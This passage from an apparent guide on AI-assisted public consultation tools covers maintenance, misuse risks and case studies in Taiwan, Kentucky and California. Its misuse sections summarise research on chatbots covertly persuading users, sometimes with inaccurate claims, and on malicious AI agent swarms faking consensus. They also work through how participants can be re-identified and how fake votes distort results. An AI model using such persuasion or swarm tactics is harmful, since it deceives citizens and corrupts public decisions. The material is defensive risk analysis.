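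The offer of free computing would be a weak incentive for most developers of democratic tools. Models take up only about 4% of the hypothetical five-person lab's budget, so the offer would hardly change its plans. It would matter much more to a group training a language model for Galician or Welsh, because training uses far more computing power than summarising a few thousand comments.

The duty would also fall unevenly, because a small lab that needs the subsidy would have to publish, while a rich company could decline it and keep its code secret. An automatic duty would also take away the lab's choice of when to release, which is a more serious problem for differential technology development. A better condition would require publication within, say, 12 months, and let an independent panel extend the delay if the lab gives specific evidence of danger. The contract should also specify whether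 the licence is copyleft or permissive, since "open source" alone leaves the recipient to decide whether others can close their versions.

A lab can meet a requirement to release its code by uploading code that nobody else can run. The funder should therefore also ask for installation instructions, a small test dataset and the prompts given to the model. It could pay the last part of the subsidy only after an outsider has installed the tool.

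### Who maintains the tool and its copies

An open licence lets anyone repair a tool but doesn't oblige anyone to do so. The AIObjectives GitHub page listed the older Talk to the City code as last updated on 29 August 2024, less than two months after the Tokyo election. By then, other users had made 17 copies, and 28 reported problems or requests were still open. The institute had moved on to the newer version, which is a sensible use of a small team's time but leaves people who depend on the old one to maintain it themselves.

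Fixes to the original code also don't reach the copies automatically. The Japanese volunteers had put their translations directly into the code, so merging in a later version from the institute would probably have taken manual work. A lab can make this easier by keeping translations, settings and model instructions in separate files. Each copy can then have its own language and still be updated with fixes.

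Anyone who follows GainForest's installation instructions gives everyone on the internet the role of "Storage Object User" for the store that holds the reports. In Google's system, this role lets people change and delete files as well as read them. That may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a town would not want strangers to be able to edit its consultation report. If the institute corrects such a mistake, existing copies will still have it until somebody notices.

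Tools that use LLMs need maintenance even when nobody has changed their code, because suppliers withdraw models and services. Cosla's copy of Sensemaker works with models from OpenAI and Mistral as well as Google's. It can score comments with an LLM or with the Perspective API, which Google is about to close, so anyone using the API must switch within weeks. Although Cosla maintains this copy, its page also includes a warning, apparently inherited from Jigsaw, that the code is "not actively maintained", which could leave a town official unsure whom to contact for help.

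Jigsaw openly presents Sensemaker as a proof of concept and tells developers to expect to provide their own support. Polis has a more durable arrangement, because the same non-profit, The Computational Democracy Project, maintains the code and hosts the tool. A 2026 preview of its website lists a paid Pro version alongside self-hosting, and asks for donations to keep Polis free. If enough organisations pay for the Pro version, users will be funding the repairs they benefit from.

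Government ownership doesn't guarantee maintenance either. Taiwan's government runs Join, a consultation platform that grew out of the volunteer project vTaiwan. After visiting Taiwan, Anno reported that Join was being used less and had lost its engineering support and its best-known champion when Audrey Tang left government. He concluded that a democratic tool must be able to survive without a charismatic leader or people to run every discussion.

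Team Mirai has not yet met that standard itself. Schneier and Sanders found that Anno was still the lead engineer for some of the party's products while serving in parliament. The party's engineers also depend partly on public funding that rises and falls with its election results. If Team Mirai lost most of its seats, rivals could legally keep using Gikai, but they would have to find their own engineers.

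A project can recruit future maintainers before it needs them. In a conversation published by moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute told Tang that he wanted contributors to Talk to the City to work through written requests for comments. People could then help without joining a chat group at the right moment or knowing anyone in the project. Written requests also leave a record of why the developers made each decision, which a new maintainer will need.

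AI agents can now do many routine repairs, such as replacing a withdrawn model or updating an old software library. But someone still has to repeat the fidelity audit after the change, answer worried officials and take responsibility if residents' comments leak. Before the release, the lab should find a second organisation that agrees to take over these duties, and give it access to the code, the servers and the web address. If the lab cannot find one, it should publish the date its support will end, so that towns don't start consultations that would run past that date.

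## Assessing how a democratic tool could be misused

A lab can't take back code it has published, so it needs to look for possible misuse before release. Most democratic tools find out what people think, group those who think alike, and help draft statements that many people will accept. Police could use these functions to find critics, and a campaign could use them to choose its targets. A ministry could use them to make it look as if the public had agreed to a decision the ministry had already made.

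Almost any software can help someone do harm, so listing possible abuses is of little use on its own. For each one, a lab should ask who would do it, what the tool would add to what they already have, what the evidence shows, and which safeguards would help. For example, an opinion map may add little for a government with informers and access to phone records, but it could add a lot for an employer who wants to know which staff would support a strike.

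### Identifying dissenters

Participants in a consultation can still be identified after their names are deleted. Suppose 2,000 people vote on a list of statements, and a police officer already knows one resident's views on ten of them from her social media posts. If half of the participants share each of those views, and the views are independent, the ten answers narrow the group down to about two people. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the officer would need more than ten, but a typical Polis participant votes about 30 times. Written comments are even easier to trace because people mention their street, job or illness.

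Opinion maps can also expose people who never criticised anyone. A woman who voted only on buses and water prices may appear beside known opposition supporters because she voted as they did on those issues. This is poor evidence of her politics, but a security service can start watching her without convincing a court.

The evidence that governments misuse political data in this way comes from settings other than consultations. An online article in the Journal of Democracy reports that Venezuela's government has allegedly used AI to analyse voter data and flood individuals with messages supporting the regime. Isabel Linzer's introduction to *Adaptation and Innovation* (2025) describes how AI avatars presented independent news about the country's contested election so that journalists could conceal their identities and avoid arrest.

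Fear also makes the data less accurate. In interviews for *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, people felt they would not be free to use social media if AI could guess their political preferences from it. They had mixed reactions to a prototype that added typos to their posts to confuse such software. Residents who distrust a consultation can protect themselves more simply by staying away or giving safe answers, and the map will then show more support for the government than exists.

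The best safeguard is to collect less data, since no court can force a lab to hand over names it never had. A lab can also delete raw answers on a fixed date and keep its servers outside the commissioning government's jurisdiction. It should not show separate results for very small groups, such as those with fewer than 20 people, but it can still report their views without saying where they live.

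These precautions conflict with openness. Outsiders can check a report more easily if they can download every vote and read every reply, but the police could then do the same. For a sensitive topic, a lab should publish the code, the model's instructions and the totals for each opinion group, and let an independent auditor examine the rest in private.

### Persuasion built on opinion maps

An opinion map shows which arguments each group accepts. Several large experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this information would be of little help to a propagandist, but that a consultation could be an unusually good place to persuade people.

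*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the candidates before three national elections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared models and techniques across hundreds of issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) studied what people did as well as what they thought. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in everyday AI use.

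| Experiment | Participants | Design | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand, Pennycook and colleagues | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | A short chat with a bot that supported one candidate | On a 100-point scale, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters 1.5 towards Trump. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 in the UK | Chats with 19 LLMs on 707 issues | 9.4 points on average, and an estimated 15.9 with every technique combined |
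| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 | Chats with seven LLMs on two US issues | On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20 points and a video advertisement by 14 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14,779 in the UK | A seven-minute chat urging people to sign a real petition | Signing rose by 12.8 points in one study and 19.7 in another |
| Velez and colleagues | 3,160 in three US states | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion, or one openly persuasive chat | 0.034 standard deviations for hidden persuasion, 0.36 for the open chat |

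The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups of the 2025 British experiments, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. A month after talking to one of the models, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Small organisations could also use this technique, because extra training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a leading company's model at the time.

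The case for worrying about opinion maps depends on whether fitting an argument to the listener (personalisation) makes it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving LLMs each person's initial position and their own explanation of it, and in some versions facts such as age and party. That is at least as much as an opinion map would reveal, yet personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that personalised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* cites several settings in which targeting did work, so the question remains open.

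A map may be more useful for getting supporters to act. In the petition studies, the chats changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mostly among people who did. The methods that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. With a map, a campaign could see who already agreed with it and contact them, if the data included a way to reach them.

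Most would-be persuaders struggle mainly to get people to listen. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of this group had encountered such an argument. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group never encountered the chatbot's counterarguments.

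Even users who encountered the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so the rarity of the arguments does not fully explain the small effect. A typical hidden attempt included 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

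These results are reassuring about ordinary chatbots but less so about consultations. Someone who joins a consultation on housing has already agreed to spend ten minutes thinking about housing, as the paid participants in the other experiments did. If a persuasive chat changes the answers of 15 in every 100 people, a campaign that gets 2% of a city of 100,000 to chat with its bot changes the answers of 300 people, or 0.3% of the city. If the same 2,000 people are the participants in a consultation and the bot is its interviewer, those 300 changes move the result by 15 percentage points.

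An AI interviewer or facilitator is a bigger danger than the map. Anyone who controls its instructions could slant it, including the convener, the lab or the model's supplier, and residents can't switch to another provider as dissatisfied chatbot users can. A lab should let the software ask questions but not argue, and should publish the software's instructions. As Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. They could pose as a supporter and then as an opponent of the plan, keep their other answers the same, and compare how hard the interviewer presses each. Publishing the map to everyone at once would also prevent one side from having it first.

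### Fake participants

Anyone who wants a particular result can invent supporters for it, including a property developer, a foreign government or the ministry that commissioned the consultation. Sympathetic activists may also be tempted. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026) ask in *AI for Democracy Movements* whether campaigners should send legislators AI-generated messages from supposed constituents.

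People have long faked petitions and public comments, but usually with identical text that staff could spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a more convincing method. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied styles, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus among independent people. Citizens often judge an opinion by how many of their peers seem to hold it, so the false consensus can lead some of them to adopt the opinion.

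The threat from AI-run influence operations is still mostly a forecast, and older operations often achieved little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and strategy while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. In one documented state-backed campaign, operators produced more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

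A democratic tool gives people a reason to create fake participants because its result feeds into a decision, though it doesn't make them any easier to create. Tools that protect minorities are especially vulnerable. Suppose that 300 residents form two opinion groups of 200 and 100, and that 80% of each group supports a statement. The statement's group-informed consensus score in Polis is 0.63. If 20 fake participants then join and vote against it, overall support falls only to 75%. The score falls to 0.03 if the software treats the newcomers as a third group, but only to 0.53 if it puts them in the smaller existing group. A convener should therefore always read the score alongside the overall vote and the size of each group.

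Software can look for accounts that behave too similarly, but swarms can learn to vary their behaviour, and genuine campaigns by people also produce sudden waves of similar comments. Schroeder and colleagues see detection as a way to make attacks more expensive, not as a complete defence. A lab should not reject comments just because AI helped to write them, since that would exclude residents who use AI to overcome a language barrier.

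It is safer to check that each participant exists. A town can post single-use codes to randomly chosen addresses, which also prevents one group from dominating the consultation. To avoid creating a list that police could use to identify participants, staff can put the codes in identical envelopes, shuffle them and keep no record of which address got which code. If the town also wants an open website, it should report those answers separately from the ones submitted with codes.

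Checking participants doesn't make them representative. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials and journalists who judge public opinion by social media in the region could mistake a fabricated consensus among internet users for the view of the nation. An honest online consultation would also miss people who are offline, so it needs meetings or paper forms too.

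### Simulated citizens

A council short of money may prefer AI participants to human ones because AI participants cost nothing and reply at once. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* explores LLMs as "digital twins" that could assist voters or act for them, using data from an experiment in which people helped build a government programme during Brazil's 2022 election. *Generative AI voting* used LLMs to imitate voters in three US presidential elections and in a city's choice of local projects. It concludes that fair ways of combining votes can withstand the biases and inconsistencies of LLMs.

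Both lines of research aim to widen participation, and a digital twin that drafts an answer for its owner to correct could help someone with little time. The danger begins when the twin's answer is used without asking the owner. Any council, consultant or ministry with an LLM could simulate people's answers this way, and a democratic tool would give them data to do it better, since a past consultation contains thousands of real comments and votes.

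A council that used an LLM to predict residents' views could misstate public support even if most of the predictions were correct. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 residents support a plan and 400 oppose it. The LLM correctly predicts the views of 95% of the supporters but only 70% of the opponents, whose reasons are more varied. It would be right about 85% of residents, but it would count 690 of them as supporters, so the council would announce 69% support instead of 60%. If a narrow majority opposed the plan, the same error rates could make it appear to have majority support.

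Even a perfect forecast would leave out things real participants can do, such as bringing news that isn't in the training data, changing their minds after hearing a neighbour, complaining about the question, or refusing to take part. Officials also owe an explanation to people who took part and lost, and replacing participants with a simulation removes the people who would ask for one.

A lab should keep simulated residents out of every published total, and its contracts should forbid training a model on participants' answers without their consent. If a public body insists on using predictions, it should first ask a random sample of real people the same question, then publish both the predictions and the real answers, with separate error rates for supporters and opponents.

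### Consultations with a fixed agenda

A consultation can mislead the public even when every participant is real and the software works perfectly. Suppose a government wants to build a motorway and asks 1,000 residents to choose between routes A, B and C. Of these residents, 600 want no motorway, but they all choose B because it would destroy the fewest homes. Of the 400 who support the motorway, 150 choose A, 100 choose B and 150 choose C. The government can then announce that 70% of residents back route B.

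A fidelity audit would not find the fault, because the report accurately describes the answers. Only the commissioning body can easily misuse the tool in this way, and it could have done the same with a paper form. The tool adds an attractive map, the impression that AI has no opinion of its own, and the reputation of an independent lab. A government that already controls the newspapers may value that reputation more than the software.

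Conveners normally write the opening statements and moderate the rest, so doing this does not prove bad faith. But some states have the motive and the organisation to exploit this control. Schroeder and colleagues describe how Ethiopia's government can mobilise online influence to support its narratives and foreign policy, and a well-attended consultation would fit easily into such a campaign.

The simplest safeguard is to let participants reject the whole proposal. They should also be able to add statements. The lab should publish every statement the moderators reject, with the reason, unless doing so would identify or endanger someone. Before the consultation opens, the government should state in writing which parts of the decision can still change. If none can, it should call the exercise an information campaign. The lab also needs a contractual right to publish the full results and to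 object publicly if an official misquotes them.

### Whether coordination tools favour cooperation or collusion

Some misuse involves no deception. A tool for finding common ground could help ten landlords agree to raise rents, or help 10,000 tenants agree on a response. Forethought's podcast *AI for civilizational sanity* discusses whether such technology is more likely to produce healthy cooperation or collusion.

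Which groups an opinion map helps most probably depends on their size. Ten landlords form only 45 pairs and could all meet in a café. Ten thousand tenants form nearly 50 million pairs, so without software they can hardly find out what they want as a group. An opinion map therefore saves the tenants far more effort than the landlords, which suggests that it mostly favours broad cooperation.

Vaintrob describes a system for private bargaining in which each party has an AI delegate that knows the party's preferences and which ones the party is willing to reveal. The delegates could try thousands of proposals and bring the best back for people to accept or reject. This could produce better treaties, but it would work just as well for a cartel. She also worries about commitment technology, which makes a promise hard to break, because the same mechanism can make a threat believable. For instance,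 a state could connect an AI that reads the news to an automatic form of retaliation, and an enemy might then set it off with a false story. She wants more research specifically on the harms of coordination tools.

A lab can ask whether the people an agreement would harm are taking part in the negotiations or can at least read the agreement. The tenants' plan would still work if it were made public, while price-fixing usually depends on secrecy. The test has exceptions, since dissidents also need to coordinate in private. A reasonable compromise is to keep individual views secret and publish the final agreement whenever it binds people who had no part in it.

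### Whether democracy movements should avoid AI

Activists who face these risks might avoid AI altogether. In December 2025, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab brought together scholars, technologists and organisers to discuss the question. According to Chenoweth and colleagues, most participants concluded that rejecting AI outright would put movements at a significant strategic disadvantage. Authoritarian governments already use it for surveillance and propaganda, and a movement that knows nothing about AI will struggle to respond. AI can also help a small team translate documents or sort thousands of notes from doorstep conversations. Ash Center's *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), from an earlier meeting, also warned that groups that avoid the tools could fall further behind those that use them.

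Workshop participants also identified drawbacks to adopting AI. LLMs tend to flatter their users and can lack local knowledge, which is dangerous when someone is planning a risky protest. New members often learn to organise by doing the routine tasks that AI would take over. A government can shut down the internet, which would disable any tool that depends on a distant server. Deepfakes might win attention but then make supporters lose trust in the movement.

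This is informed opinion, not measurement. The people who attended were already interested in the subject, and the group planned its first rigorous evaluation only for autumn and winter 2026. Their conclusion is convincing for learning about AI and for work on public information, but less so for a tool that records what members think. Sorting members' views by hand takes some evenings, whereas a movement may lose its organisers if its opinion map reaches the police. Movements probably lose more by avoiding AI in general than by using it, but they have good reason to refuse an opinion map of their own members unless it runs on a computer they control and stores no names.

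### A review before release

The workshop's participants agreed that designers of AI tools should assume "surveillance, adversarial use, and cross-border diffusion". In a small lab, two people can review a tool for these risks in about two weeks. They should work with an outsider who knows the politics of the place, a security tester, and someone from the group with the most to lose. Before discussing the fee, the lab should write down what would make it stop.

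The reviewers first list all the data the tool collects, including server logs and backups, and record who holds each copy and who could obtain it legally or by force. They should also consider the next government, since answers that are harmless today may be dangerous after an election or a coup. For each of the five risks, they then estimate how much the tool would help each likely misuser. The earlier calculation of time gained by good and bad users can inform this estimate, but no average benefit should excuse a serious danger to identifiable people.

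Three tests can replace some of the guesswork:

- Fifty volunteers take part in a trial consultation. The tester learns what a colleague might know about each of them and tries to find their answers.
- Staff add invented participants, equal to 5% of the total, to a copy of an old consultation and see whether the main conclusions change.
- If the tool talks to people, staff give it matching answers from opposite sides and check whether it treats them alike.

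Even if the tester identifies none of the 50 volunteers in the first test, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, 1,200 people could be identified in a consultation with 20,000 participants.

### An opinion map for a government that restricts protest

In this invented case, a government bans most demonstrations and has jailed several organisers. It wants to end fuel subsidies, and the last attempt led to riots. Its planning ministry offers a five-person lab $300,000, about four months of the lab's budget, to map the views of 20,000 citizens. The ministry wants people to log in with their national identity numbers. It also wants to write all the statements, keep the data on its own servers and approve the report.

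| Risk | What the government already has | What the opinion map would add | What the lab should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dissenters | Informers, phone records and files on known organisers | The views of thousands of people who have never protested | No identity numbers, no individual answers for the ministry, and servers abroad |
| Persuasion | State television and paid commentators | The arguments that each region finds acceptable | No AI interviewer, and publication to everyone at once |
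| Fake participants | Loyal party members and officials who can take part on request | A way to present them as public agreement | Shuffled codes from a body that both sides trust |
| Simulated citizens | Ordinary opinion polls | Material for imitating critics | A ban on training models, and deletion of the raw answers within 30 days |
| Fixed agenda | Control of most newspapers | The endorsement of an independent foreign lab | An option to keep the subsidy, open statements, and publication without approval |

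The ministry might learn from the map that people would accept higher fuel prices if bus fares fell, and so avoid both a bad policy and another riot. But the possible harm is severe. Suppose that 5,000 participants criticise the plan and the security service would act against 1% of them, or 50 people, if it knew who they were. If there is a 10% chance that it obtains the identified data, the expected number of victims is five, and they would be in danger because they trusted the lab.

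Removing the identity numbers would reduce this risk, but the lab shouldn't treat the problem as solved until the tester has tried to identify people from their answers alone. The lab should also privately ask local lawyers and civic groups whether citizens could safely decline the invitation. For example, employees of a state company can't safely decline if their manager watches them log in.

The lab should decline if any of the following is true:

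- The government insists on linking answers to people, or could probably make the link itself.
- People could face punishment for refusing to take part or for what they write.
- The ministry alone controls the statements, or can block or edit the results.
- The government won't say which parts of the decision are still open.
- The local people most at risk advise against the project.
- The lab could not stop the consultation and delete the data on its own authority.

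The lab should refuse the ministry's original terms. It should also refuse if the ministry accepts every requirement in the table but local groups still object, because those groups understand the danger better than a foreign engineer does and would suffer from a mistake.

The ministry may reply that a less scrupulous contractor will do the work instead. That may be true, and if the lab's code is already open, the contractor can use it. But by refusing, the lab would still withhold its staff, hosting and reputation, and its reputation is the hardest of these for a contractor to replace. The possibility of a worse supplier justifies taking part only if the lab would change the terms, for example by keeping identity numbers out of the system.

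If the ministry accepts the terms and the local groups agree, the lab should plan how to withdraw before the consultation starts. One named person should be able to close the consultation and destroy the raw answers within an hour, without asking the ministry or waiting for a board meeting. The lab should rehearse this with test data and agree in advance that a participant's arrest for something they wrote is sufficient reason to do it.

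## Getting public bodies to use a tool and measuring what changed

Few clients will be as dangerous as the planning ministry in that example. A small lab is more likely to work with a council that thanks participants, publishes the report and carries on with its original plan. In that case, even an accurate opinion map reduces no risk.

### Why governments leave people's views unused

*Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) draws on the author's nearly two decades of helping American local governments consult residents. In his experience, officials reliably bring people together and collect their views, but are not inclined to do anything with those views. Officials benefit politically from holding a meeting but gain very little from analysing the notes. They also fear that if they listen, people will hold them to account for more than they can deliver.

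Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas*, a case study of a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, blames slow analysis instead. Sorting thousands of written replies by hand can take weeks, and consultations often stall at that point. If slow analysis is the obstacle, a lab's faster tool should lead to more decisions, but if officials have no reason to act, they will ignore the extra reports it produces.

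In Bowling Green, analysis was a small part of the wait between the public vote and a finished plan. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that AI saved 28 days of work. Residents stopped voting in March 2025, and the county expects to finish the resulting plan by the end of 2027, about 1,020 days later. Even if the supplier's estimate is right, the tool shortened the wait by less than 3%. Committees, drafting and further consultation take up most of the remaining time.

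### What to agree before a consultation opens

A lab has the most influence over a public body before residents start writing, while the body still needs its help. The lab should use that influence to get the body to state in writing which decision is at stake, who must respond and by when, and how the organisers will find participants. The following wording is invented for a town consulting on its buses.

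| What to settle | Wording that commits nobody | Wording that residents can check |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "Your views will shape the future of our buses" | "The council will decide whether the number 7 runs after nine o'clock" |
| Who responds | "The council will consider the findings" | "The transport committee will accept, amend or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons" |
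| The date | "In due course" | "By 30 June, before the committee sets next year's budget" |
| Recruitment | "Everyone is welcome" | "We will write to 4,000 random addresses, and report answers from the open website separately" |

The committee can still reject every recommendation, but it has to explain its decisions by a set date, which makes ignoring residents more awkward than answering them. The lab should choose that date by working backwards from the budget vote, because a report that misses the vote may have to wait a year for the next one.

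Answering also takes staff time, and public bodies rarely budget for it. California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) analyses a bill that would make the state's consultation programme permanent. The office that runs the programme expected to absorb its own costs, but according to the analysis, helping with consultations could plausibly cost other agencies more than $150,000 a year in total. The bill gives those agencies no money for this work, so they have good reason to keep their answers short.

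The lab can also arrange for residents and officials to go through the draft results together. Gordon describes how Evanston, Illinois, obtained health data in 2022 showing that life expectancy in its mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the data, the city invited residents to examine it and add what they knew. He says this made people willing to work with the city instead of disputing its figures. This is one example from an advocate of the method, but a small lab can easily copy it.

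If a public body won't name a decision, the lab should probably find another client. The five-person lab in the earlier budget runs only four consultations a year, so one that influences no decision wastes a quarter of its field work.

### Taiwan: new taxi rules after a Polis conversation

The best-known case of a government acting on a Polis conversation is Taiwan's handling of its dispute over Uber. In 2015 more than a thousand people voted in a conversation run by vTaiwan, the civic-technology community. The statements with broad support then helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting of officials, Uber and taxi representatives. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app and that did not have to be yellow. Drivers still needed a professional licence. The rules fitted the widely shared view that the government should use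 Uber's arrival to improve taxis in general.

The rules did not end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after Taiwan raised its fines, and returned two months later by working with licensed car-rental companies. The ministry might have written similar rules without Polis, since taxi drivers were protesting and many other governments were regulating ride-hailing at the time. The conversation probably helped most by showing officials a position both sides could tolerate.

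By vTaiwan's own count in 2018, more than 80% of the 26 issues it had discussed led to government action. But vTaiwan generally took up an issue only if the responsible ministry agreed to take part, and a ministry that volunteers for a consultation has usually already decided to do something. The figure is therefore better evidence that it helps to secure a ministry's commitment first than that the software is effective.

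Talk to the City has had no comparable success in Taiwan. Audrey Tang supported the tool while digital minister, but that does not show that any Taiwanese decision depended on it.

### Bowling Green: a million votes and an unfinished plan

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. Its elected head, Judge-Executive Doug Gorman, wanted a 25-year plan for the growth. The county worked with Google's Jigsaw, the Computational Democracy Project and a local strategy firm, Innovation Engine. Residents proposed ideas and voted on them in Polis, and Jigsaw's Sensemaker sorted the results.

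According to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes between 14 February and 17 March 2025. The average participant voted on 131 of the 3,940 ideas, which is only about 3% of them but far more than in a typical Polis conversation. Turnout was about 5% of the county's population. This is a fairer figure than Apolitical's comparison to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, because people from the whole county could take part.

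The turnout was still very high for a county whose public meetings usually attract fewer than 200 people. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* describes volunteers recruiting at soup kitchens, flea markets, international grocery shops and a college basketball game. Libraries took iPads to areas with less access to technology. But the website stored no demographic data, which protected participants but also means that nobody can check whether this outreach produced a representative group.

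The county promised little in return. During the consultation, Gorman described the result as a plan that "decision-makers can take a look at", according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*. He hoped much of the work would be complete by the end of 2025. Eight groups of local volunteers were to turn the ideas into recommendations. They presented nine priorities to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

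The public report and the priorities differ in emphasis. The report's list of frequent topics includes sidewalks, traffic on Scottsville Road, flooding and grocery stores. The nine priorities in Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) begin with telling the area's story consistently, attracting new kinds of talent and supporting start-ups. None of their titles mentions traffic, sidewalks or flooding, although the priority on land use and infrastructure could cover all three.

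The choice of groups may explain some of this, because the initiative had separate groups for storytelling, talent development and economic development, and each made recommendations in its own field. Some of these ideas had public support. Bowling Green Daily News' *Gorman talks tech, entrepreneurship* (2026) reports that residents especially favoured modernising policies to help entrepreneurs. But a lab should consider who will interpret its report, because they can change the emphasis without changing any votes.

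According to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026), the commission's staff and Innovation Engine then sorted all the data again, including the votes, into the categories of the comprehensive plan, the county's main policy on land use. They are using the results to draft goals with the volunteers, and have scheduled another round of meetings and surveys for the second half of 2026. A lab could avoid some of this repeated work by asking for the plan's categories before it opens the consultation.

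The county's clearest action so far has been to ask the federal government for money to redevelop the riverfront, which Gorman said the consultation had shown to be a priority. The county had already held numerous planning sessions about the riverfront, so the consultation did not start the project, though it may have strengthened the case for funding. An amphitheatre is a more likely example of residents' influence, since the county began exploring the idea in response to their feedback, but it has not yet decided to build one.

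Google Cloud also reports that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. That figure measures their hopes, so the county could repeat the question after it adopts the plan in 2027 and ask people to name something in it that came from them.

### Engaged California: three consultations by one state

California launched Engaged California in February 2025 and has used it for three quite different groups.

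| Subject | People taking part | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from the Los Angeles fires | More than 900 | 1,300 comments and 19 policy options | Organisers point to buried power lines, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits |
| Making state government more efficient | 1,469 state employees | More than 2,600 ideas | A network for employees who want to try new ways of working |
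| AI, work and the economy | Open to all residents; the announcement of the results gave no total | Three main themes, published in October 2026 | No decision yet |

Jeffery Marino, the programme's director, co-wrote an opinion article in the Miami Herald saying that the fire survivors' plan is "now visibly shaping decisions". Carnegie Endowment (2025) praises the programme for tying public input to detailed recommendations, and adds that political culture changes only if people repeatedly see their views influence policy. But after a fire on this scale, officials would have discussed power lines and building standards anyway. Better evidence of the plan's influence would be a draft rule from before the consultation, a final rule that differs from it, and an official's explanation that residents' comments caused the change.

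Dates can show that a consultation didn't cause a change. California Office of Data and Innovation's *State employees share ideas on making California government more efficient* (2026) illustrates "efficiency in action" with a fellowship whose members worked on a simpler portal for grants. The employees' ideas can't have led the office to create the fellowship, because it started in July 2025, the same month the consultation opened. The network for employees is a more plausible result, because the office says the consultation revealed the need for it.

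The AI consultation was the first to invite the whole state. It opened in May 2026 with online questions, followed by live discussions in small groups. The California Governor's Office promised in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that these groups would reflect the state's workforce. The organisers planned to choose members by lottery from participants who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Such a lottery can balance ages and occupations, but it excludes people who never signed up, such as a warehouse worker who distrusts both AI and the state.

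Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will help guide policy. The governor announced them on 13 October and his term ends in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will be responsible for most of any response.

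AB 2103, as amended in April 2026, would help with this problem. It would keep the programme going under future governors and require yearly reports on each consultation, including what happened after the previous year's consultations. It would also bar outside donors from choosing topics or joining the deliberations. Officials could still reject participants' recommendations, but the public could find out whether they had.

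### A publicly drafted constitution for an AI model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model, a list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. The participants proposed 1,127 statements in Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting principles matched ideas in the constitution written by Anthropic's staff.

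*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) explains that Anthropic removed duplicates from the results, slightly reworded the principles and used them to train a research model. In Anthropic's tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the staff's constitution, and was about as capable. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to train Claude 3, which it released in March 2024.

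A single principle is a small result from 38,252 votes, but it is unusually easy to trace. It also reached users within about five months of Anthropic publishing the experiment, because Anthropic could act on the result itself. Nobody outside the company could make it use that principle or any other. OpenAI's grant programme also left OpenAI free to decide what to adopt.

Little public information is available on what any of the four projects cost. Their organisers should publish at least the staff and volunteer hours, since a council trying to copy Bowling Green would need to know how many hours its volunteers spent at flea markets.

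### How much power each process handed over

Ovadya and colleagues offer a way to compare such projects by how much decision-making power an authority has transferred to a democratic process. Their Democracy Levels framework is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The bus examples below are invented.

| Level | What the process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
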